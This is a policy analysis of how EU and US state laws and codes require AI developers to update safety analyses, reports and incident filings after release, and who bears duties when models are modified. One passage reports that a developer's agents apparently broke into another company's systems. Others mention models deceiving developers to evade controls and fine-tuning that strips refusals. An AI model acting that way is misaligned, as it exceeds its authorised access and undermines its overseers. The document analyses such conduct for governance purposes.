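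A hosted model is easier to recall than an aircraft. OpenAI, for example, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. The time aviation takes to fix hazards therefore does not justify slow corrections to hosted models. Developers cannot recall a model as easily once its parameters are published, so they have to do more of the safety work before release.

Medicine is a better comparison than aviation for discovering new behaviour. A drug stays the same while doctors prescribe it to new kinds of patients and combine it with other drugs, much as customers connect an unchanged model to new tools. But doctors can usually observe a side effect in a patient, while harm from a model's advice may be impossible to trace to the model.

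The written rebuttal could apply to AI with little change. When an outside researcher or customer reports a credible new hazard, the developer would have to revise its hazard log by a deadline or explain in writing why it won't. Thirty days would be reasonable for a slow-moving problem such as emotional reliance but far too long for agents that are already attacking another company, so urgent cases would need an equivalent of the FAA's emergency directive. It would also make sense to send letters to every affected company on the same day, since a technique that gets past one model's refusals may well work on another's.

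Postmarketing requirements could help with the hazards that take longest to find, for example by making developers keep retesting a released model with the best public scaffold.

Change control plans are harder to transfer because they depend on a defined use. The X-ray software is for finding collapsed lungs in adults, so using it on children is clearly outside the plan. A general-purpose model has no such boundary unless its developer sets one, which could be based on what the model can access. For the code assistant, the plan might allow larger budgets, up to the highest the company had tested, but require a new review for any connection to a live database.

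Under all of these arrangements, some hazards are still discovered only after people have been harmed. Doctors recognise many side effects only after patients have suffered them, and the FAA acted on MCAS only after 189 people had died. Regulators can learn this way when each accident is limited and investigators can trace its cause. If the first accident could be a catastrophe, developers and regulators have to act on test results and near misses instead.

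## What must a model's developer update by law?

Laws in the EU, California and Illinois require AI developers to keep certain safety documents current, and the EU's rules go furthest. Drug companies have 30 days to answer the FDA about a newly found risk, but none of these laws sets a similar deadline for an AI developer that learns its released model can do more than its tests showed.

### The EU's Code of Practice

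Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. The article doesn't specify how often providers must repeat the risk assessment.

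The detailed guidance is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign can show compliance by following it, while others must prove compliance in their own way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

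A signatory keeps two documents. The Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks in general, like the frontier safety frameworks developers already publish. The Model Report covers a particular model and goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It is closer to a hazard analysis than the Framework is, because it contains the risk assessment and the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

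Under Measure 1.2, the company assesses each model continuously, before and after release. It chooses when to run quick tests and justifies these trigger points in its Framework. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, a rise in the computation available for each answer, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. If the quick tests, later monitoring or an incident raise concerns, the company looks more closely or repeats the full assessment. In a full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It may keep any part of an earlier assessment that is still sound.

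Quick tests reveal only what the company thinks to try, so Measure 3.5 adds monitoring after release. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, checking public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and forums for patterns of use. A company that did all this would almost certainly have noticed AutoGPT when it was the top trending project on GitHub, but it would have missed the code assistant's scaffold if the customers had kept it private.

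The company must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

What the company learns this way can change the list of risks. Measure 2.1 fixes four that every signatory has to assess:

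- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- people losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Beyond these, the company compiles its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take into account its monitoring, serious incidents and near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' own frameworks largely lacked this kind of routine for adding hazards. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, so a company could add emotional reliance on a chatbot. The list is only for systemic risks, so one customer's lost data, hazard H1 in the code assistant's analysis, would not belong on it.

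For each risk, Measure 4.1 has the company define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment (the doubling time D in the validity formula), tests that understate the model's capabilities (u), and people getting around the safeguards. The Code does not give a size for the margin, which is understandable when nobody seems to have measured D, but it does mention the accuracy of similar past assessments. A company that recorded how far its earlier tests fell short would have at least some basis for estimating u.

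Measure 7.2 comes closest to making companies specify when a safety analysis expires. In the Model Report, the company justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and states the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are validity conditions, which outside reviewers found too informal in Google DeepMind's safety case. For the code assistant, a good condition would be that the model completes eight-hour hacking tasks with the best public scaffold. However, Measure 7.2 doesn't require the conditions to be measurable, so a company could write "a significant change in the threat landscape", and nobody could tell afterwards whether that had happened.

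### When a Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires an update once the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
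3. People use the model, or build it into products, in a materially different way.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Something suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a marked improvement in test methods.

The fifth example matters most for hidden abilities because it applies even if neither the model nor its uses have changed. It resembles the FDA's rule that a new analysis of old data can count as new safety information.

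A company must also give the AI Office an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if, for every risk identified, the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.

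The exception for unchanged models depends on the company having checked for changes, and a company that hasn't tried the latest public scaffolds can't know that nothing has changed. The exception for an imminent successor is weaker on safety, because customers may keep using the old model for years. The five grounds for an update still apply to the old model, but the company then has no fixed date by which it must check for them.

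The company assesses the Framework less often. Under Measure 1.3, it does so at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework, or its compliance with it, is no longer adequate. It checks whether it has followed its processes and whether they will suit the models it expects to have over the next year. Every update to either document needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. thezvi found that the list of changes in OpenAI's framework was incomplete, which this requirement would fix.

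### Deliberate changes and discovered ones

Suppose the maker of the code assistant builds a scaffold that lets the model run commands, and offers it to customers. If that change calls for an update, the Code requires the company to finish the new assessment and the updated report before it puts the scaffold on the market. If a customer builds and publishes the same scaffold instead, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The model can then do the same things for the same people, but the company assesses the risk only after it has arisen.

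The distinction is sensible up to a point, because a company can delay its own launch but not the release of somebody else's software. However, the looser deadline applies where the danger is already present, and the Code sets no specific time limit for it.

As a rough estimate based on other parts of the Code, the full report could reach the AI Office about eight weeks after the company learned of the scaffold, even with instant internal approval. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing and running most evaluations. The company must then give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The Code defines "confirmed" as having received the required internal approvals, so the company controls when those five days begin. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers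 that it is acting in good faith.

The company should protect people without waiting to finish the paperwork. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may keep offering a model only while the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. In the scaffold's case, the company could limit hacking requests to vetted accounts on the first day and finish the report later.

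### Deadlines after harm has occurred

The Code is much more exact about incidents. A company must file its first report within a fixed number of days after it learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
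| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

American states have their own deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and in Illinois that period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

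The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. OpenAI established on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the Code's timetable applied to that research model, the first report was due by 25 July. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The intrusion would probably have counted there only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

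After an incident is reported to an authority, somebody still has to reopen the hazard analysis. Under the Code, an incident or near miss is itself a ground for an update, even when it involved another company's model. Other signatories with models similar to OpenAI's therefore had reason to re-examine their own reports after July.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties to update fall on "large" developers, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with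 a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the developer revisits it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

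The developer publishes a separate transparency report for each model, with summaries of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer decides what counts as substantial. SB 53 does not require it to revise the report when someone learns more about an unchanged model. In safety engineering terms, California requires developers to keep their hazard analysis procedure up to date, but not the analysis of each released model.

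Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their own. The three-month default is more frequent than any fixed schedule in the EU's Code, and the requirement also covers the period before release. But it applies only to assessments the developer has made, so it doesn't guarantee a new one each quarter.

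SB 53 also makes a large developer's own promises enforceable, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework. If the framework commits the company to retest a model whenever a better public scaffold appears, the retest becomes a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise triggers, which carry more legal risk than a promise to review matters when necessary.

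The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) will require large developers to establish and publish safety protocols when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the amendment brought the act closer to California's SB 53, a developer that complies with California's yearly review will probably be close to meeting New York's requirements too.

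The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's rules on reviews and modified models almost word for word. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028.

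The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied, explains any material departure and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. An audit could therefore reveal that a developer had ignored its own update triggers. But the audit covers compliance with the act, so a developer with few triggers could pass easily.

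| | Who has to update | What triggers an update | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Grounds to doubt the justification, or six months for the most capable models. A year for the Framework | Before release for a deliberate change, "reasonable" time for a discovered one | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
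| California | Large frontier developers. Smaller ones owe only a basic report on new or modified models | A yearly review of the framework. A new or substantially modified model | 30 days to publish a changed framework. On or before deployment for a model | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Probably much as in California | Probably much as in California | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
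| Illinois, framework from 2028 | As in California | As in California, with a yearly audit | As in California, and 30 days to publish the audit | The public. State authorities also receive the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million, in the bill before final passage |

The EU penalty is for breaking the AI Act, since the Code is voluntary. It could be far larger than the American penalties. A fine of 3 percent would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

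### One scaffold under four sets of rules

Suppose it is March 2028, when all four sets of rules are due to be in force. In a large developer's own tests, its model solved 12 percent of a set of hacking tasks. An outsider then publishes a scaffold that raises the unchanged model's score to 36 percent. In its Model Report, the company states that its safety justification holds only for scores below 30 percent. The company last updated that report and last reviewed its American framework on 1 January 2028.

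| | Is an update due? | By when? | Who decides that grounds exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, because a listed condition has come true | Within a "reasonable" time, and by 1 July at the latest if this is one of the company's most capable models | The company first, but the AI Office can challenge its judgement |
| California | No, unless the company's own framework makes such a result a trigger | Otherwise at the yearly review, by 1 January 2029 | The company, though the Attorney General can sue if it ignores its own framework |
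| New York | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| Illinois | As in California | As in California | The company, with an auditor checking afterwards |

The answer under EU law is clear only because the company had put the 30 percent condition in writing. Without it, the company would have to judge whether the new score "materially" undermined its justification. A rise from 2 to 6 percent is also a tripling, but it might leave the model far below any dangerous level, in which case the company could reasonably leave the report unchanged.

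The EU answer also depends on whether someone at the company notices the scaffold. The time allowed starts when the company becomes aware of the grounds for an update, which on its own would give companies a reason not to look. The monitoring duty in Measure 3.5 guards against this, since a company that never checked public repositories would struggle to justify not knowing about a popular scaffold.

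One accepted way to comply with Measure 8.1 is to make an executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for monitoring risk but not for research or products. An executive without those other duties has less reason to conclude that a tripled score changes nothing.

The scaffold would also affect later tests. The Code requires evaluators to at least match the methods of the misusers they have in mind and the scaffolds they expect people to use. Once the outsider's scaffold is commonly used, a test without it would no longer meet that standard. The company may also have skipped parts of the assessment for smaller models by showing that those models were no riskier than this one. If this model no longer qualifies as a safe point of comparison, the company has six months to find another or assess the smaller models in full.

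In the three states, an unchanged model with an outsider's scaffold is probably not a "substantially modified version", because the developer hasn't deployed anything new. A better test score isn't a critical safety incident either. California and Illinois do prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The company's old claim about the model's hacking ability was presumably honest when made, but that defence would be much weaker if the company repeated the claim to customers after learning of the 36 percent. The company therefore has some reason to correct the claim before the yearly review, though it could also avoid the problem by saying nothing.

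### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For existing models, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Some models may therefore spend another year in use before anyone can penalise their providers for an outdated assessment.

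The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider for documents and information, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The Commission has reportedly sent its first requests for information, though accounts differ on the date, and put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. A request for information is the mildest of these powers and does not imply that a company has broken the law. The Commission could request every version of a Model Report, with its log of changes, to see how long a company took to respond to each discovery and begin to settle what a "reasonable" time is.

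In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same restriction in the version before final passage, and that version also barred private lawsuits based on the act. A customer who discovered that a developer had ignored its own triggers could report it but couldn't sue under the act to force an update.

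### Too vague or too heavy?

The texts easily support the complaint that the duties are too vague. A developer's duty to update depends on words such as "material", "reasonable" and "appropriate", and the developer applies them first. Stelling and colleagues objected to Google DeepMind's framework on similar grounds. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and as much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

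The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company, because this area most needed clarification. The checklist should help, but it was published on 28 October, more than a year after the Code and nearly three months after enforcement began.

Flexible wording has advantages, though, because no single deadline suits both an attack in progress and a harm that builds up slowly. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regarded the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models, and suggested that it might influence expectations worldwide.

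Critics who find the duties too heavy have focused on the number of separate laws in the United States. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. For the same incident, a developer could face a 72-hour deadline in two states and a 15-day deadline in a third, while also working through the EU's four categories. The Trump administration has favoured a single federal law for similar reasons.

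Lawyers disagree about how serious the differences between the three state laws are. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. That seems right for updates, at least in California and Illinois, where a developer could use one yearly review and one set of documents to comply with both laws. Illinois must also designate federal rules that developers can follow instead, if any are at least as strict on incident reports and require equivalent audits. California may designate federal rules for incident reports.

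The EU's duties probably take more work than any of the American ones, because they require a full assessment every six months, with outside evaluators and weeks of testing. A developer that wanted an analysis as deep as Google's five-month STPA pilot would struggle to start from scratch twice a year. The Code reduces the work by letting companies keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still sound and by simplifying some duties for smaller firms. The European Commission also argues that signing the Code takes less administrative work than proving compliance by other means, though the Commission has an interest in persuading companies to sign.

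Both complaints can be right because they concern different duties. The fixed reviews can require work when little has changed, while the rules for a discovered change leave the timing almost entirely to the developer. A written rebuttal like the one the FDA accepts would reduce the second problem without adding much unnecessary work, since a company with good reasons for not updating its analysis would only have to write them down.

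### Who keeps the legal lists current?

New capabilities can also make the lists of hazards in statutes out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This will help if developers begin to reach dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10^26 calculations. But the yearly review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model became dangerous in a way that this definition omits, the department would have no duty to point that out, and the legislature would have to change the law.

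Illinois has given its emergency management agency a broader task. From January 2029, the agency must report every year on incidents, relevant developments and any updates it recommends to the act. Those updates could include new kinds of catastrophe, but this agency too can only recommend them. New York's act has a section on rulemaking authority, and regulators can usually change a rule faster than legislators can amend a statute.

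In the EU, the AI Office is responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews of the Code, and the Commission can amend the thresholds for systemic risk without a new act of parliament. The open list in Measure 2.1 offers a quicker way to address new dangers, because signatories compiling their risks must consider relevant information from the AI Office and its panel of independent scientists. The AI Office could therefore warn every signatory about a new danger on the same day, as the FDA aims to do with drug companies, and each would have to consider it in its next assessment, even if the four fixed risks stayed the same.

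## Who must act when others change the model?

Most legal duties to update a safety analysis fall on the model's developer. But the code assistant's customers built the scaffold themselves. There can also be several companies between a developer and the people its model affects. One may fine-tune the model, another may build it into a product, and a third may use that product in its business. The table shows what each company can see and change, and what EU law requires of it. "High-risk" is the AI Act's category for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and medical devices.

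| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it must do in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests, and usage records if it hosts the model | The model, and customers' access if it hosts the model | Keep its documentation for product makers current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing that risk |
| Downstream modifier | Its own training data and tests, but little of the original training | Its own version of the model | Usually nothing as a model provider, unless the change is very large |
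| Product maker | The tools, the scaffold and the intended setting | Everything around the model | Assess and document the product if it is high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Business using the product | What happens in daily work | Permissions, working procedures and whether to use the product at all | Monitor a high-risk product, report risks and suspend use if necessary, from the same dates |

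The business at the end of the supply chain will often see new behaviour first, but it can change only how it uses the model. A developer that hosts its model can restrict it for everyone within a day, but may not know what a customer's scaffold does.

A company can also hold several of these positions. The customers who built the scaffold were both product makers and users, and they did not change the model's parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a product maker as the provider of a model that nobody has changed if it sells a product containing the model in the EU although the developer has clearly ruled out distribution there.

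### The one-third line

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modifier used more than a third as much computation for the change as the developer used to train the original.

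For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24. (The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.) The table shows how much computation various techniques would take for a model of this size, based on the shares of training computation that Davidson and colleagues found.

| Change | Share of original training | Operations | Distance from the line |
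|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's line | 33% | 3.3 × 10^24 | |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | 10% | 10^24 | 3 times below |
| Orca's fine-tuning | 2.5% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 13 times below |
| Upper end of typical fine-tuning | 1% | 10^23 | 33 times below |
| WebGPT's fine-tuning | 0.01% | 10^21 | About 3,300 times below |
| A new prompt or scaffold | None | 0 | Can never reach it |

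Most changes that raise a model's capability therefore fall far below the one-third threshold. Even the most expensive change in the survey, training on cleaned scientific text, falls far below it, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved results on maths tests as much as a 67-fold increase in training computation would have. Their individual estimates are rough, but a much smaller gain would still be significant in the ordinary sense of the word. They cite a figure of $50 million for GPT-4's training computation, a third of which is about $17 million, so the threshold mostly concerns companies with large budgets.

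The rule has an odd exception for the largest models. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and a modifier who can neither learn nor estimate the figure has to use a substitute threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, whatever the model's actual figure. Suppose a developer secretly used 5 × 10^26 operations, and a customer fine-tunes the model with 1 percent of that, or 5 × 10^24. If the customer knew the developer's figure, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^26, far more than the customer used. Because the customer doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, and the customer counts as a provider.

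A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the original model. Normally the modifier must document only its own change and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### Why a third, and what critics want instead

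The Commission wanted to spare small companies. Many EU businesses adapt other companies' models, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that a small modification should not make a company take on all of a provider's obligations. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation, so companies modifying large models would have crossed a fixed threshold more easily.

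If developers cannot foresee the effects of changes above the line, the Commission presumably expects them to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The original developer of a model with systemic risk therefore remains responsible for fine-tuning below the line, through the safety margin and the Model Report that the Code of Practice requires. For a model without systemic risk, the rules for general-purpose models don't require the developer or a modifier below the line to assess such dangers.

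Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", or checking whether a change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They suppose that the training data contained several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. Training on a few news reports takes almost no computation, so the Commission's computation threshold could not detect this kind of fault.

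Computation is a poor measure of danger. A modifier could train a model to write attack code, or remove nearly all its refusals as OpenAI did in worst-case tests, with far less than a third of the original training computation. But computation is easy to count, while consequence scanning requires a small company to judge a risk before it knows whether it has any duty to assess risks. A short list of changes that always trigger that duty, such as removing refusals or training on hacking and dangerous biology, would probably catch the worst cases with little burden on everyone else.

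The Commission has some room to do this, because its guidelines are not binding, they call the line "indicative", and the underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly. It seems unlikely to do so soon, since its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently reach the line, and the approach may change as modifiers use more computation.

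Hosted models offer another way to handle inexpensive changes. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer usually keeps control of the parameters, which the Commission considers an important factor in deciding which of the two made the change. It would be sensible to hold the developer responsible in such cases, because it can inspect the training examples and refuse the job. Developers and customers can also divide the work by contract, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses.

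### When the purpose changes

Article 25 of the AI Act covers whole systems, and computation plays no part in it. Under the official text, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on an existing high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

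*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not trained any model, but it is now the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose.

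Other cases are less clear. A company might license the chat system for all its staff, and people in the personnel department might start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr doubts that this use is clearly enough connected to a high-risk purpose. If it were, a great many ordinary users would become providers. Article 25 is written for a company that decides to change a system's purpose, so it fits even less well when the chat system's developer adds tools and planning and the system then takes part in high-risk work on its own initiative.

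Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both contributed support or comments. Companies like these would benefit from narrow rules. The problem is still real, because a general-purpose system has no initial assessment for a defined use to compare a change against.

A hazard can also arise in a system that nobody has modified. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker retrains it on data from newer patients under a plan approved in advance, and its accuracy improves. But a "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients, so the alarm system may be working outside the range its maker tested. The update probably does not count as a substantial modification, and nobody changed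 the alarm system, so neither maker is clearly required by law to act. Only the hospital can see both systems, and it may not know that the meaning of the score has changed.

Article 25 would probably not apply to the code assistant's scaffold, because writing software is not in itself one of the high-risk uses. The article would apply to a customer who used the same assistant to rank job applicants.

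### Later dates and a duty to share faults

None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A new ability that users discover in an older, unchanged system would therefore not bring it under the rules.

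The same regulation strengthened the original provider's duties to a company that takes over its role. The original provider must supply technical documentation, give access for testing, and pass on "known limitations and failure modes", which comes close to handing over the hazard log. The article does not specify whether the original provider must also pass on faults it discovers later, although the general duty to "closely cooperate" could be read that way. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking these duties at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

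However, an original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious developers will be tempted to put such a clause in every contract, and a customer who ignores it would then have to analyse the system without the developer's help. The clause would not protect a developer that markets its own system for hiring, because under draft Commission guidelines, terms of use cannot keep a system out of the high-risk category if its marketing promotes high-risk uses. According to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

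### After the parameters are published

A developer that publishes its model's parameters can keep revising its analysis, but it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. On the European Commission's reading of EU law, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues after an open release. For a model without systemic risk, EU law exempts a developer that uses a free and open licence from keeping technical documentation current, but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

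Reducing the risk is the hard part, because the Code of Practice may require a withdrawal or recall. The developer of an open model can take down its own download page and cancel plans for a more capable version, but neither step removes the copies people already have. Websites that host models could remove modified versions, but the Commission regards whoever develops and uploads a model, rather than the site hosting it, as the provider.

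Legislators have started to recognise this difference. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. If someone gets around those measures, the provider should correct the problem, but the European Parliament and Council add that what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. This applies only to the new bans on sexual images and child abuse material. As a general principle it would be fair to developers, but they would have the least duty to correct the releases that are hardest to correct.

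After release, a developer can still do some useful things.

The developer can warn people, but finding them is difficult. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence still counts as free and open if the developer verifies users for safety reasons, so a developer could ask for a contact address before each download. It would have to use the addresses only for the model's security and gain nothing commercially from them, because the Commission otherwise treats collecting personal data like charging a price. This register would be much less complete than the FAA's register of aircraft, since anyone could pass on a copy of the model, but it would probably include many of the companies that build products on the model.

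The developer of an open model can test derivatives, which are versions that other people have modified. Popular derivatives are often public, so the developer can download them and run the same dangerous-capability tests it runs on its own release. Government institutes and academics can also do this without anyone's permission. More people can therefore discover a new hazard in an open model, although nobody can remove the hazard from every copy.

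Strengthening defences elsewhere can also help. If a developer learns that a modified version of the model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, it can warn the makers of the affected software before attackers use the flaw. This works for hazards with an obvious point of defence, but does much less against persuasion or emotional reliance, where there is no flaw to repair.

### Who pays for the harm?

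Liability law decides who has to compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to keep their analyses current. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and several of its rules concern changes after the sale:

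- A court judging whether a product is defective takes into account its ability to learn or acquire new features after release.
- A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist at release. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing update that was needed for safety and was within its control.
- A manufacturer's control can continue after release for as long as it is able to supply updates.

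The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, so the developer could hardly rely on how safe the model seemed at release. Where national law permits this defence, the developer can argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. But the relevant period includes the time when the model was still under the developer's control, so this argument becomes much weaker once somebody has published a scaffold that reveals a dangerous ability.

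The directive would do little for the code assistant's business customers. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use it for professional purposes. If the assistant deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but a company that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contract or other law.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that this rule should match the AI Act exactly, so that every new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under liability law. That would be simpler for companies, but courts are free to decide otherwise. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a modifier who stays below the guidelines' threshold of a third of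 the original model's training computation may still face claims.

Hacker and Holweg suggest working out who caused a fault by keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the same input. If the original behaves well, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. This test is practical for errors such as the false accusation but less reliable for dangerous abilities. An original model may refuse to write attack code despite being able to, and a modifier may have removed only the refusal. The comparison would then point to the modifier, although the ability came from the developer.

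The directive names AI systems but not models separately, so it is uncertain how it treats a model supplied on its own. A model inside a product can count as a component, and the model's maker can be liable if it made the product defective. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product. A small product maker might therefore be held responsible for a capability in a model that it downloaded for free and could not fully test.

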